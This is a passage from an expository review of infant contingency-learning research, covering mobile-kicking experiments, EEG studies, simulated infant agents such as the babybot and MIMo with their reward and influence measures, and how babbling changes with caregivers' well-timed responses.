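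Infants who had only just come out of the cradle kicked less at baseline than those who had already been free for several minutes, but they had caught up by the final phase. Three-month-olds can therefore learn the connection without months of unrestricted kicking. The study had no non-contingent group, but the comparison between legs makes general excitement an unlikely explanation for the difference. Another seven infants took part but provided no usable data, five of them because they were too fussy.

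The age at which infants detect a contingency also depends on the action and its effect. Fujihira and Taga cite an experiment with a pacifier wired to produce sounds. Two-month-olds sucked more when the sounds depended on their sucking and less when they did not. Watanabe's two-month-olds had not made this distinction with the mobile. Babies have much more practice at controlling their mouths than their arms, which might explain the difference.

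Where babies look can also show that they have detected a contingency, even if they don't move more. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, showed five-month-olds a live video of their own legs beside a video that did not match their movements. The babies looked longer at the one that did not match. To tell the two apart, they had to relate what they saw to what they felt their legs doing.

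Jacquey, Fagard and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Sensorimotor Contingencies in Infants before the Age of 1 Year*, reviewed research on contingencies between infants' actions and what they sense. They accepted that babies seem able to detect some of these contingencies from birth or even earlier, but concluded that babies may not be equally sensitive to all of them. If a baby doesn't detect that its movements control a mobile, that is therefore weak evidence that it can't detect contingencies at all.

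### Trouble in the laboratory

Most of the early successes came from studies in infants' homes. Rovee-Collier's team reported losing 70 per cent of babies in their laboratory, whereas similar procedures at home typically lost between none and 5 per cent. The babies in the laboratory also kicked less vigorously and paid less attention at first. Tcaci Popescu and colleagues list other laboratory studies that excluded up to 74 per cent of infants for crying, sucking their fingers, rolling over or becoming drowsy. In one study, 11 of 29 three-month-olds never reached the learning threshold. In another, seven-month-olds detected the contingency but five-month-olds did not.

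The 2019 experiment by Jacquey and colleagues retained most of its infants and had a proper control group, but the effect was small. The researchers tested 104 infants aged four, six and eight months, with about half of each age group in the control group. Each infant wore a motion sensor on each wrist and sat on a parent's lap. For infants in the experimental group, moving one arm made a smiling cartoon face move on a screen and sometimes rang a bell. Control infants saw a replay of what another infant of the same age had produced.

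Over the full four minutes, the two groups moved their arms about equally, but infants who controlled the face increased their movement faster and moved the connected arm more than the other arm. The older infants did no better than the younger ones on either measure. The researchers suggest that eight-month-olds, who are busy reaching for and handling objects, may have had little interest in a face they could not touch.

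The videos suggest another explanation. The sensors responded to very small movements, so a baby could move the face by kicking or rocking hard enough to jolt the connected arm. A coder who did not know which infants controlled the face looked for repeated actions that seemed to anticipate its movement. Sixteen infants in the contingent group kept repeating an action other than moving just the connected arm, such as kicking, swinging their heads or making sounds. Two were four months old, seven were six months and seven were eight months. No infant in the control group did this.

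These infants had apparently noticed that they could move the face, but had not worked out which of their movements did it. P(face moves | kick) was higher than P(face moves | no kick) because a hard kick also moved the connected arm. To work out that the arm was responsible, a baby would have had to kick without moving it, or move it without kicking.

### An experiment at the wrist

Tcaci Popescu and colleagues changed the set-up to make the contingency easier to detect. They put the effect on the infant's body, using bracelets that lit up and played tones for half a second. The effect was either on or off, so its strength no longer depended on how strongly the infant moved. Only a sharp movement of the connected arm triggered it, though the threshold started lower and rose in steps to help infants discover the connection. Both bracelets lit up together, so infants could not tell from the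 lights which arm was responsible.

The team recruited 60 six-month-olds and analysed 37, of whom 20 controlled the bracelets and 17 saw them light up at random at similar rates. The main comparison left out one control infant whose movement was far outside the usual range. Over five minutes, infants who controlled the bracelets averaged 0.301 on a measure of arm movement, compared with 0.195 for the others. They also moved the connected arm more than the other arm (0.337 versus 0.265).

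Researchers usually average movement over a minute or more, but Tcaci Popescu and colleagues also divided the session into ten-second and one-second periods. The two groups began at about the same level and diverged within the first minute. In that minute, the connected arm's activity also rose faster than the other arm's. This early difference between the arms is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five minutes separately.

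Movement then levelled off among the infants who had control, while the comparison group's movement rose slowly to the same level. A study that measured only the fifth minute might have found no effect of control. The comparison group's slow rise also shows how much restlessness alone can increase movement in five minutes.

The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the researchers tested the control group after the contingent group, so they did not assign infants to the two groups at random. They also changed several features of the earlier experiment at once, so we can't tell from the results whether the position of the effect, its abruptness or the weight of the bracelets made the difference.

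The researchers looked for signs that infants were testing the connection. They counted vigorous movements, defined as the top quarter of each infant's own range, in the 13 seconds after each flash, leaving out the first second. Infants whose movements triggered the flashes made vigorous movements about three percentage points more often in this period than at other times, and the increase was larger in the connected arm. The control group showed almost no difference.

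Tcaci Popescu and colleagues take this to mean that infants tended to repeat a movement that had just triggered a flash. But babies also move in bouts, and for infants who controlled the flashes, every flash came just after a vigorous movement of the connected arm. That arm might have moved again soon even without a flash. A better comparison would be with what infants in the control group did after equally vigorous movements.

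### Tracking the feet and the mobile

Most studies of the mobile paradigm record only the baby. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, tracked the mobile too. They placed reflective markers on 16 infants aged three to four months, and eight infrared cameras recorded the position of each foot 100 times a second. Ribbons ran from one foot to a pivoting wooden bar. When the foot pulled the bar, a sensor measured the bar's tilt and a motor spun a mobile with coloured cubes above the baby's face. A bigger pull made the mobile spin faster.

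The experiment had four phases. First the mobile hung still. Then an experimenter made it turn, taking care not to match the baby's movements. Next the baby's foot controlled it for up to six minutes. Finally, the researchers detached the ribbons and the mobile stopped. Each of the other phases was meant to last two minutes, but the researchers cut a phase short if they could not soothe a crying baby.

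When the mobile first moved by itself, the babies' foot movement fell by 34 per cent. The sight of a moving toy therefore did not by itself make babies of this age move more, which fits what Watanabe and colleagues found in three-month-olds. Movement was still low in the first minute that the babies controlled the mobile, when the connected foot travelled 6.42 metres on average. In each baby's most active minute of controlling it, the foot travelled 10.12 metres, and it moved about as much after the ribbons came off.

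Part of the rise from 6.42 to 10.12 metres comes from comparing each baby's first minute with its busiest, which would usually be higher even if the baby's movement merely fluctuated. Much of the rise may also be a recovery from the initial drop. The babies averaged 6.07 metres a minute while the experimenter moved the mobile. If the 34 per cent drop refers to the same measure, they had started at about 9.2 metres a minute, 9 per cent below the later peak.

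The researchers also calculated how closely the speeds of the feet and the mobile rose and fell together during the first minute of each phase, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Mobile still | Experimenter moves mobile | Baby moves mobile | Ribbons detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected foot and mobile | – | 0.24 | 0.73 | – |
| Other foot and mobile | – | 0.20 | 0.46 | – |
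| The two feet | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

*On the emergence of agency* (Sloan and Kelso, 2022), an earlier version of the work, mistakenly swaps the last two figures for the phase of control in its text, giving 0.52 for the other foot and the mobile and 0.46 for the two feet.

The increase from 0.24 to 0.73 does not show that the babies had learned anything. The connected foot drove the motor, so the mobile would have moved with it even if the baby had noticed nothing. The other foot's 0.46 probably has a similar origin, because that foot could not move the mobile but tended to move along with the one that could. If this were the only link and the relationships were linear, the expected figure would be about 0.73 × 0.52 = 0.38.

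The figures show how much information was available to the babies. The connected foot was a better guide to the mobile's movement than the other foot, but the other foot was also quite informative. Sloan and colleagues found that in most of the infants who sped up substantially, the feet became less coordinated around the time movement increased most steeply. This change could help a baby identify the connected foot, or it could happen because the baby had already begun to favour it.

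### Why pauses are informative

A baby must pause to estimate the second half of the formula, P(event | no action), and a few pauses may not be enough. Suppose again that a mobile moves at random half the time. With 20 intervals of kicking and 20 of rest, the standard error of the estimated contingency (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.16. With 38 intervals of kicking and two of rest, it is more than twice as large, about 0.36. A program that tossed a coin to choose between kicking and resting would usually get close to an even split.

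The babies in Sloan and colleagues' experiment also came fairly close, typically moving for 3.2 seconds and pausing for 2.3 seconds while they controlled the mobile. The researchers see this stop-and-start pattern as a strong sign that infants were probing their relationship to the mobile. Similarly, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues found that infants who had control tended to show both more stillness and more vigorous movement at the wrist.

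But babies could produce this pattern of moving and pausing without intending to test anything. Sloan and colleagues describe one boy, infant 104, who froze whenever the experimenter made the mobile turn. Once his own foot controlled it, he moved, the mobile turned, he froze, the mobile stopped, and he moved again. In the first minute he alternated between about 3.2 seconds of movement and 3.5 seconds of stillness. A baby that always froze at the sight of a moving mobile would fall into this rhythm automatically. The pauses would still give it useful evidence, as aimless kicks can. To show that babies pause in order to find out whether they control the mobile, researchers would need to find that they pause more when they are uncertain, even if the mobile moves just as often.

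### Was the discovery sudden?

Sloan and colleagues argue that some infants suddenly discover their control, and they interpret that moment as the emergence of conscious agency. Group averages can't show whether learning is sudden. If three babies' foot speeds each jump from 6 to 12 metres a minute, but in the second, fourth and sixth minutes respectively, their average rises gradually from 6 to 8, 10 and 12. The researchers therefore calculated the speed of each baby's connected foot over a sliding one-minute window and found the point where it rose most steeply.

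Infants whose movement rose enough to pass a 150 per cent cutoff fell into three groups, according to whether their steepest rise came early, midway or late in the phase when they controlled the mobile. The rise was most abrupt in the early group, which included Infant 104. After 60 seconds of stopping and starting, he paused for about 25 seconds, and at around 95 seconds his rate of movement nearly doubled. Later, after another short pause, he settled into brief, fast kicks that each turned the mobile about twice. Infant 120 also passed the cutoff, but her movement was still increasing slowly after six minutes.

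Infant 104's record is consistent with sudden discovery, and his later kicks suggest increasingly precise control. But any irregular curve has a steepest point, so the method will identify a "moment of discovery" even in a baby who has discovered nothing. One check would be to give other infants six minutes with a mobile they do not control and measure how abrupt their steepest rises are. This experiment's non-contingent phase can't serve as that check because it lasted two minutes at most and always came first.

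Sloan and colleagues compare the discovery to a phase transition, an abrupt change of state like water freezing. In many physical systems, fluctuations grow as such a change approaches. They also grew in some other infants, but in infant 104 they shrank, which the researchers interpret as growing certainty. If either pattern counts as evidence for a transition, neither is a strong test of the theory.

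Even a real jump in kicking could happen without insight. In Kelso and Fuchs's mathematical model, the mobile's movement speeds up the kicking, which moves the mobile more, and this feedback alone can make kicking rise rapidly.

A sample of sixteen babies is enough to show a large average change, such as the drop when the mobile first moved by itself, but too small to establish three types of learner, especially as only babies who passed the cutoff entered that analysis. Sloan and colleagues describe infant 104's path as one of several, and they propose that such differences might eventually help to identify babies at risk of developmental problems. That would first require testing the same babies more than once, to find out whether the same ones are early discoverers each time.

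## Whether infants predict an effect or repeat what was rewarded

If infants move more when they control a mobile than when someone else does, they have responded to the contingency between their movement and the mobile's. They could be repeating a rewarded movement, which psychologists call operant reinforcement. The moving mobile may also excite them, so that they kick harder, which moves the mobile more and excites them further. Or they may kick because they predict that kicking will move the mobile, and only in this case would they have anything like a causal model.

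Each of these explanations implies that infants will kick more while the mobile is connected. Yet for many years, researchers took the increase as evidence that young infants have a sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, outside events.

### A simulated baby that expects nothing

In 2018, Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues challenged that inference with a simulated infant called a "babybot". As Spisak and colleagues describe it, each of its four limbs can be at the top, middle or bottom of its range, and can move up, move down or hold still. The program tends to repeat movements that produce an effect. It stores no information about what the mobile will do, yet the limb connected to it comes to move more than the others, at a pace fairly close to real infants'.

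In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) built a similar agent with rules simple enough to work through by hand. Each limb starts with a 0.2 chance of moving at each step. When a limb moves, that chance rises by 1 per cent if the mobile responds strongly and falls by 0.5 per cent if the mobile does not respond.

The connected limb always moves the mobile, so its chance of moving keeps rising. Another limb's chance rises only if the connected limb moves at the same time. At first this happens one time in five, so the average change per movement for the other limbs is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 per cent, and the agent comes to favour the connected limb. Once the connected limb is moving in more than a third of steps, the average change for the other limbs becomes positive, so an agent that only repeats rewarded movements can also look generally excited.

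The babybot shows that favouring one limb isn't enough to establish that an infant has a causal model. Infants may still have one, since an infant who fully understood the ribbon might kick the same way.

### A leg and a mobile that drive each other

The model that Scott Kelso built with Armin Fuchs needs neither rewards nor predictions. It treats the leg as an oscillator that settles into a steady rhythm, and the mobile as one that comes to rest unless something pushes it. Kelso, in *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency*, gives the equation that links them:

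dδ/dt = ay² − kδ

Here δ is the force driving the leg, y is how far the mobile swings, a is how strongly the sight, sound and feel of the mobile stimulate the infant, and k is how quickly the force fades. If the swing stayed constant, δ would settle at ay²/k, so doubling the swing would quadruple the force.

Kicking leads to more kicking in this way until its rhythm nears the one at which the mobile swings most, and then it levels off. If a is below a critical value, kicking hardly increases. According to the model, a small difference in how stimulating infants find a mobile could therefore produce a large difference in how much they kick.

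When the ribbon comes off and the mobile stops, ay² falls to zero and δ decays in proportion to e^(−kt). The model's leg keeps kicking, but less and less, as infants did in Rovee-Collier's original experiment. Kelso takes the infants' continued kicking as a sign that they have formed predictions. But his own model produces continued kicking without containing any predictions, which is a reason to doubt that interpretation.

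However, the model doesn't explain why three-month-olds remember a mobile a week later and kick at it even while it hangs still. With y at zero, nothing in the equation would start them kicking, whereas an agent that had stored a value for kicking could start while the mobile was still. The model also includes only one leg, so it can't explain how infants come to favour one limb over another.

### After the mobile stops responding

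Researchers then became more interested in what infants do after the effect stops. In the simple reward-learning agent, every failed movement lowers the chance of another, so movement can only decline. In Kelso and Fuchs's model, the drive can only fade. An infant who expects the mobile to move might instead try harder for a while, a pattern called an extinction burst. The babybot did not produce one, and Zaadnoordijk and colleagues suggested that researchers look for such patterns.

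But an infant could show a burst without predicting anything. In Sloan and colleagues' experiment, infants moved less when the mobile turned by itself, and one boy repeatedly froze to watch it. If infants pause their kicking whenever the mobile moves, they may kick more when it stays still, until they lose interest. A burst mainly in the connected limb would be better evidence of prediction, because freezing and general frustration should affect the other limbs too.

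In *From Movement to Action*, Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius describe an experiment published in 2020 that looked for both a burst and a sign of surprise in the brain. The team invited 65 infants aged 3 to 4.5 months to the laboratory. Each wore motion sensors on all four limbs and a cap of electrodes that recorded electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The infants saw a still picture of a mobile for two minutes. For the next three and a half minutes, moving one arm made the picture wiggle and played a sound. The picture then stayed still for another two minutes.

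The researchers looked for a mismatch negativity, a dip in voltage that occurs when something breaks a learned pattern. They expected it 200 to 350 milliseconds after the infant moved the arm that had controlled the picture, and they compared the last phase with the first. The picture did not respond in either phase, so what the infants saw could not explain any difference in the brain's response. The difference might come from their experience of control in between, or from having been in the experiment longer.

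Thirty-six infants completed the phase in which they had control. They moved more and more during it, but as a group they showed no extinction burst. Only 22 infants provided enough clean EEG data (at least five usable movements in each phase), and as a group they showed no mismatch negativity either.

The researchers then divided the 22 infants by whether their average voltage in that time window was negative or positive. Earlier work had found that the brain's response to a mismatch changes from positive to negative between two and six months, so positive and negative responses might have cancelled out in the group average. Infants with a negative response moved the controlling arm more than the other arm, both while its movements had an effect and after they stopped having one. They also had a more pronounced burst of movement in that arm than infants with a positive response. The two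 groups did not differ in age.

Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius conclude that only some infants of this age build a causal model. The negative responses alone are poor evidence of this, because random variation would have put about half the infants in the negative group even if none had noticed anything. But those infants also behaved differently, which does need explaining. Prediction would explain it, but so might a difference in how vigorously they moved, which could affect both the movement counts and the electrical signals around each movement. And if younger infants respond to a mismatch with a positive voltage, some infants in the positive group may also have noticed the missing effect.

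Movement increased at a similar rate in both groups while the infants had control. With so few infants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. But if larger studies confirm the result, it would support the conclusion from the babybot that increased movement is weak evidence of what an infant expects.

Fujihira and Taga cite another EEG study, by Marlene Meyer and Sabine Hunnius, in which three-month-olds' brains responded differently to events the infants produced than to irregular external events. This also suggests that infants' brains register a link between action and effect, but the difference might arise because events that follow an infant's own movements are easier to anticipate than irregular ones.

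Spisak and colleagues note that only some studies of the mobile find a burst. Researchers can miss a short burst when they average over a minute, or over infants whose bursts come at different times. Infants who are upset at losing control of the mobile may also be the most likely to drop out. In the EEG study, the session ended early if an infant repeatedly became fussy.

### A model driven by surprise

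John Watson noticed that infants often coo and smile at a mobile they control. He thought they might be using a mechanism for finding social partners, in which they act and then wait for a reply. Nicholas Butko and Javier Movellan built this idea into an agent that chooses its actions to reduce its uncertainty about whether something is responding to it. According to Spisak and colleagues, the agent accounted for the behaviour of infants whose sounds made a simple robot move, but its calculations are probably too demanding for a brain.

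Spisak and colleagues wanted an agent that predicts effects by simpler means. Theirs has four limbs, each with an activity level between 0 and 1, and one limb controls a mobile. Every quarter of a second it goes through these steps:

1. A small neural network takes in the limbs' latest activity and the mobile's last signal. It puts out 600 muscle commands and a prediction of the next signal.
2. The commands set the limbs' activity. About 25 of them affect a given limb strongly, another 25 affect it moderately and the rest hardly at all, and one command can affect several limbs. Random motor noise then shifts each limb's activity by up to 0.3 in either direction.
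3. The agent compares its prediction with the mobile's actual signal. An error above 0.1 counts as a surprise.
4. The agent updates a table that records its interest in ten ranges of activity for each limb. A surprise raises interest in the current range to 1, and an unsurprising result lowers it by 0.1.
5. The network adjusts its connections to predict better, to move the limbs towards the most interesting ranges and to stay near a resting level of activity.

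Suppose an arm's activity is 0.46 and the agent's interest in the range from 0.4 to 0.5 is 0.6. If the mobile does what the agent predicted, interest drops to 0.5. If the mobile's movement surprises the agent, interest rises to 1 and then takes ten unsurprising results to fall to zero. The agent therefore keeps trying movements whose effects it can't yet predict and learning to predict them.

Spisak and colleagues say that the agent receives no reward. Xu and Triesch reply that designing what a network minimises is much like designing a reward, so the approach may not be a real alternative to reinforcement learning. They have a point, since raising interest after a surprise encourages some movements over others, just as a reward would. But the mobile's movement has no built-in value for this agent, whereas it does for the babybot, and the agent does not try to maximise a total over time.

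The researchers ran 20 simulated infants with a mobile that was either on or off, and 20 with one that moved in proportion to the connected limb's activity. They compared the results with data from six-month-olds. In both versions, the connected limb became more active than the others, and agents that controlled the mobile moved more overall than agents that received a replay of another agent's mobile.

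The match was far from exact. The agents took more than a minute to favour the connected limb, while infants did so within the first minute. The agents also varied much less than infants. With the on-off mobile, agents without control were more active at first, and the agents with control took about two minutes to overtake them. The researchers had no explanation for this.

They then removed or changed parts of the model to find out which ones it needed:

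| Change | On-off mobile | Proportional mobile |
|---|---|---|
| No learning from prediction errors | No limb preference | No limb preference |
| No pull towards interesting movements | No limb preference, less movement | No limb preference, less movement |
| Fewer muscle commands | About 100 are enough | Some runs fail even with 300 |
| Almost no motor noise | No limb preference | No limb preference |
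| Motor noise cut to 0.1 | Quick preference for connected limb | Connected limb ends up *less* active |
| Motor noise tripled to 0.9 | Slight preference | No clear preference |
| No pull towards a resting level | Little change | Little change |

Without noise, the limbs' activities are too similar for the agent to work out which limb controls the mobile, but with too much noise, the network can hardly control the limbs. Varied movement may therefore help infants only up to a point, since too much variation would stop them from repeating what they find.

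Spisak and colleagues suggest that infants may also need components like these, but the results only show what this model needs. The babybot learned to favour the connected limb without predictions or muscles, so an infant could in principle do the same.

The model's extinction bursts were as inconsistent as those of infants. Averaged across runs, the model showed no burst with the on-off mobile and an apparent burst with the proportional mobile, but individual runs showed no clear sudden rise. This weakens the case for using the burst as a test, because all of these agents were making predictions, and an infant without a burst may be making them too.

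### Rewarding influence

An agent could also be rewarded for having an effect, whether or not the result surprises it. In *From Kicking to Causality*, Xu and Triesch (2025) tried this with MIMo, the simulated infant used in BabyBench. They placed MIMo on its back under a mobile and fixed its head and torso. At each step, it chose which of 12 joints to move, and each chosen joint moved in a random direction. During a 25-minute session, an invisible rope joined one limb to the mobile from the sixth minute to the twentieth.

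The researchers compared four rewards: the distance the mobile travelled, the amount of change in what the agent saw, its surprise at the result, and a new "causal action influence score". The score measures how far the outcomes that follow an action differ from outcomes in general:

influence of action = W( P(outcome | action), P(outcome) )

W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If you picture each distribution as a pile of earth, W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves.

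Suppose a mobile moves 4 centimetres after every kick and otherwise stays still, and the agent kicks in half of all steps. Half of all outcomes are then 0 and half are 4, while every outcome after a kick is 4. Turning the first distribution into the second means shifting half of the outcomes by 4 centimetres, so the score is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If kicks had no effect, the two distributions would match and the score would be 0.

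When nothing else disturbed the mobile, agents learned to move the attached limb whether they were rewarded for distance, visual change or influence. Surprise rose when the rope was first attached, then fell as the agent learned to predict the result. The researchers then shook the mobile throughout the session with a random 40-newton force, reapplied 200 times a second. This made distance and visual change high and erratic whether or not the rope was attached. Only agents rewarded for influence still learned which limb to move.

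The shaking was always present, so it appeared both in the outcomes that followed a kick and in outcomes in general. Comparing the two could therefore isolate what the kick added. Distance and visual change measured only total movement, most of which now came from the shaking.

Adding surprise to the influence score also made the reward jump when the rope came off, which encouraged the agent to move the limb more for a while. The researchers had included surprise specifically to produce this kind of extinction burst, so the result shows that prediction error can cause one, but not that it does in infants.

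The score has an odd feature. "Outcomes in general" include the results of the agent's own kicks, so the more it kicks, the less a kick stands out. If p is the share of steps in which it kicks and D is the distance between outcomes with and without a kick, then

influence of kicking = (1 − p) × D

In the example, where D is 4, an agent that kicks in 90 per cent of steps scores only 0.4 for kicking, and one that never stops scores 0. The reward therefore depends on some pauses for comparison, as an infant's evidence does. The later model in *Infants and Mobiles* largely removes this problem by averaging a limb's scores for moving and for keeping still. In the example, the agent that kicks 90 per cent of the time would score 3.6 for keeping still, so its average would be 2, the same as if it kicked half the time.

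### When influence is only correlation

The score compares what happens *when* the agent acts, not what would happen if something *made* it act. Xu and Triesch note that the two are equal, P(outcome | action) = P(outcome | do(action)), when no confounder affects both the action and the outcome. To see why, let s stand for the situation the agent is in, including anything that might affect both. Then

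P(outcome | action) = Σ P(outcome | action, s) × P(s | action)

P(outcome | do(action)) = Σ P(outcome | action, s) × P(s)

where Σ means adding up over all situations. The formulas differ only in how much weight each situation gets. When watching, we give more weight to situations in which the agent tends to act. When intervening, we weight each situation by how often it occurs. The results will match if the agent is equally likely to act in every situation, as when a coin decides, or if the situation makes no difference to what follows the action.

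In the earlier example of the draughty room with no ribbon, the toy moved in 74 per cent of the minutes in which the leg moved and in 50 per cent of all minutes. The influence score would be 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24, although the leg had no effect on the toy. Among only the minutes with a draught, the score would be 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, and it would also be 0 among the minutes without one.

MIMo chooses its actions based on its situation, given by its 47 joint angles and a 64-number summary of what it sees, but the influence score doesn't account for that situation. If the agent came to kick mainly when the mobile was already swinging, kicks would tend to precede more swinging and so score higher, even if they didn't cause it. The agent could avoid this by calculating the score separately for each situation, comparing P(outcome | action, s) with P(outcome | s). With so many possible situations, it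 would need a model that generalised from similar ones.

Shaking the mobile tested this problem only weakly. Xu and Triesch call the force a confounding variable, but it was random and independent of what the agent did, so it mainly added noise. A more demanding test would include something like the draught, perhaps a light that prompts the agent to kick and also precedes a push on the mobile. The experiment compared two uses of correlation, one of which allows for what would happen without the agent's action, more than it compared causal inference with correlation.

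### Remembering more than one sound

Most of these simulations concern learning within a few minutes, but in *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants*, Spisak, Benad and colleagues asked what might change between birth and two months. They modelled a 1999 experiment by Philippe Rochat and Tricia Striano, in which newborns and two-month-olds sucked a pacifier that played a sound whenever they pressed hard enough. The sound's pitch rose with the pressure in some phases and was random in others.

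When pitch followed sucking pressure, two-month-olds more often sucked just hard enough to trigger the sound, and their average pressure above that threshold was lower. Newborns showed no such difference. A hard enough suck was rewarded with a sound in both kinds of phase, so the older infants must have been sensitive to how the sound varied, not only to whether it came.

The model included seven factors that might change with age: predicting outcomes, preferring novelty, fatigue, strength, memory for past sounds, noise in hearing and noise in movement. The researchers ran it with two learning methods. One adjusted a network to reduce errors, much as in the mobile model, and the other used reinforcement learning. After testing combinations of the factors, they concluded that the change depended mainly on memory. Simulated newborns remembered only the last sound, while simulated two-month-olds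 remembered the last five.

Memory could plausibly help, because it takes several notes in a row to tell whether pitch depends on pressure. If an infant sucks steadily, the pitch will stay steady in the phase where it depends on pressure and jump about in the other.

The evidence for memory is modest, though. The researchers correlated each factor except strength and fatigue with the difference in threshold-level presses between the two kinds of phase. For memory, the correlation was 0.18 under the first learning method and 0.28 under the second, so memory accounted for about 3 and 8 per cent of the variation. Motor noise had a stronger correlation under the first method (0.28), and novelty preference had a stronger one under the second (−0.66). The researchers chose memory because it mattered under both methods.

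The simulated two-month-olds differed from the simulated newborns in memory and also had a preference for novelty, which the newborns lacked. With the first learning method, 13 of 20 simulated infants at each age pressed at the threshold more often when pitch followed pressure. The difference was much larger in the older group and was statistically significant in 12 of the older infants and 2 of the younger ones.

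Both methods also produced extinction bursts at the simulated age of two months, although Rochat and Striano had not reported any. The reinforcement learning agent's bursts were larger and more consistent. Because that agent learned both to predict sounds and to seek reward, a burst doesn't separate reward learners from predictors as neatly as it seemed to with the babybot.

### What a fitting model can show about infants

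As with babbling robots, a model that behaves like infants shows only that its mechanism is *sufficient* for the behaviour. Such evidence from the babybot was enough to refute a bad inference, but it can't show which mechanism infants use, because very different models produce the same rise in movement.

A good fit is also weaker evidence when the researchers have adjusted the model to achieve it. Spisak and colleagues chose a learning rate partly because it gave the best match to infants. In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch searched for the weight on surprise that best reproduced an extinction burst in Rovee-Collier's data, and scaled the size of the response to match. A model would be more convincing if, with its settings fixed, it predicted the results of a new experiment before anyone ran it.

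*Infants and Mobiles* makes two such predictions. In an "inverted" experiment, the mobile moves by itself and stops when the infant moves one particular limb. The simple reward-learning agent, which treats movement of the mobile as the reward, moves that limb less and the others more. The agent with the influence score moves that limb more, because stopping the mobile counts as influence just as much as starting it.

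In the other experiment, moving the limb makes the mobile less predictable by pushing it strongly in one direction or the other at random. An agent that measures control by how much its actions reduce uncertainty fails to detect its effect on the mobile. An agent that uses the influence score detects the effect, because the outcomes with and without movement still differ. Xu and Triesch predict that infants in both experiments would move the connected limb more than their other limbs.

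The inverted experiment, in which kicking stops the mobile, would be informative only if infants kicked more. Infants who understood the effect of kicking but enjoyed watching the mobile move would keep the leg still, as the reward-learning agent does. More kicking would count against the explanation that infants are simply rewarded by the mobile's movement, though some might find its stillness rewarding. The researchers would also need a control in which kicking doesn't affect the mobile, which their simulations lack, to check that infants were responding to the effect of their kicks.

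Experimenters could also change how much infants want the effect. After infants had learned to kick, they could watch the mobile move by itself until they grew bored. The experimenters would then test them with the mobile still and disconnected. Infants who kick *in order to* see the mobile move should kick less from the start of the test than infants who had grown bored with a different toy. Infants who merely repeat a rewarded movement should kick as much as before, because nothing has yet made kicking itself less rewarding.

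## How babbling changes with the responses it brings

A babbling baby hears itself at once, and somebody nearby may smile, come closer or answer. This social feedback is less dependable than the sound of its own voice. Caregivers respond to roughly 30 to 50 per cent of infants' sounds in everyday interaction, according to Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*.

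### Hearing one's own voice

By about seven months, hearing infants regularly produce canonical syllables such as "ba", in which a consonant and a full vowel join quickly and cleanly. Warlaumont (2020), in *Infant Vocal Learning and Speech Production*, reports that infants with severe or profound hearing loss and no hearing aid typically start at ten months or later. They also use more consonants made in the throat and more glides like the "y" in "yeah". Since deaf infants make speech-like sounds about as often as hearing infants do, hearing seems to affect which sounds infants make more than how much they vocalise.

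Warlaumont suggests that infants are interested in the sounds and sensations their movements produce. A deaf baby can still feel its vocal folds vibrate. Touching the tongue to the roof of the mouth changes the sound a great deal, but a baby who can't hear the change has less reason to repeat the movement.

Deafness can also change how other people respond, so the delay in deaf infants' babbling could come partly from missing replies. Warlaumont cites evidence that adults answer children with hearing loss less often. In *Turn-Taking and Vocal Coordination in Mother–Child Mixed-Hearing Dyads*, a study of Italian children with cochlear implants, well-timed responses made up 21 per cent of what hearing mothers said to these children, compared with 29 per cent for mothers of hearing children. Infants whose caregivers sign to them babble with their hands, so babbling can also develop through sight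 and movement.

### Smiles and touches at the right moment

Researchers can isolate the effect of response timing by telling mothers when to respond to their infants. Science News' *Babble Rousers* describes an experiment, published in 2003, in which the psychologists Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West did this. They studied 30 infants, averaging eight months old, during three ten-minute periods of play with their mothers.

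In the first period the mothers played as usual. In the second, half of them smiled, moved closer and touched the baby right after it made a sound, but didn't speak. The other mothers, following instructions through headphones, reacted in the same ways but usually not right after a sound. In the third, all the mothers played as usual again.

The babies who received immediate responses began to produce more syllables such as "da" and "gu" almost at once. They also took deeper breaths, articulated more clearly and sounded less nasal. In the last ten minutes all the babies vocalised less, but those who had received immediate responses still made more syllables and more finely articulated sounds than the others.

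The mothers said nothing during the middle period, so the babies had no speech to imitate. Reward doesn't fully explain the result either. If a mother responds the same way to coos and syllables, she rewards both equally, and the baby has no reason to shift from one to the other. Perhaps the babies had already learned at home that syllables get better results, and used them once their mothers became attentive. Well-timed attention may also have excited them, making them breathe more deeply and speak more clearly, but excitement alone would not easily explain why the difference lasted into the final period.

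### Taking up a pattern without copying the sounds

Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade then tested whether 9.5-month-old babies learn from the content of a response as well as its timing, in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008). According to Warlaumont, a researcher in a control room told each mother when to respond and what kind of sound to make. Some mothers said fully resonant vowels. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* explains that others said words that alternated consonants and vowels.

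In the contingent condition, a mother approached and spoke immediately after every speech-like sound her infant made. In the non-contingent control, infants heard the same amount and type of speech, but its timing did not depend on their sounds.

Infants who heard well-timed vowels produced more fully resonant vowels, and infants who heard well-timed words produced more consonant–vowel syllables. Infants in the control condition adopted neither pattern. The new sounds matched the form of the mother's speech but not its particular consonants and vowels. For example, a baby whose mother said "baba" might say more things like "dada".

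The contingent mothers answered every speech-like sound, so a vowel and a syllable were equally likely to bring a response, whichever kind of speech the mother was using. A simple reward learner, which only repeats what brought a reward, would therefore have changed in the same way in both groups. The infants in the two groups changed differently, so the content of the responses must have influenced them. Hearing the speech wasn't enough by itself, because the control infants heard it too.

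A more elaborate reward account could still work if babies enjoy hearing replies that resemble what they just said. If a mother always replies with syllables, her baby's syllables will bring a match and its vowels won't, so the baby will produce more syllables. But to find "dada" similar to "baba", the baby would still have to recognise the pattern they share despite their different consonants.

Neither account requires a causal model. The infants may have taken up their mothers' patterns without expecting "dada" to bring their mothers closer.

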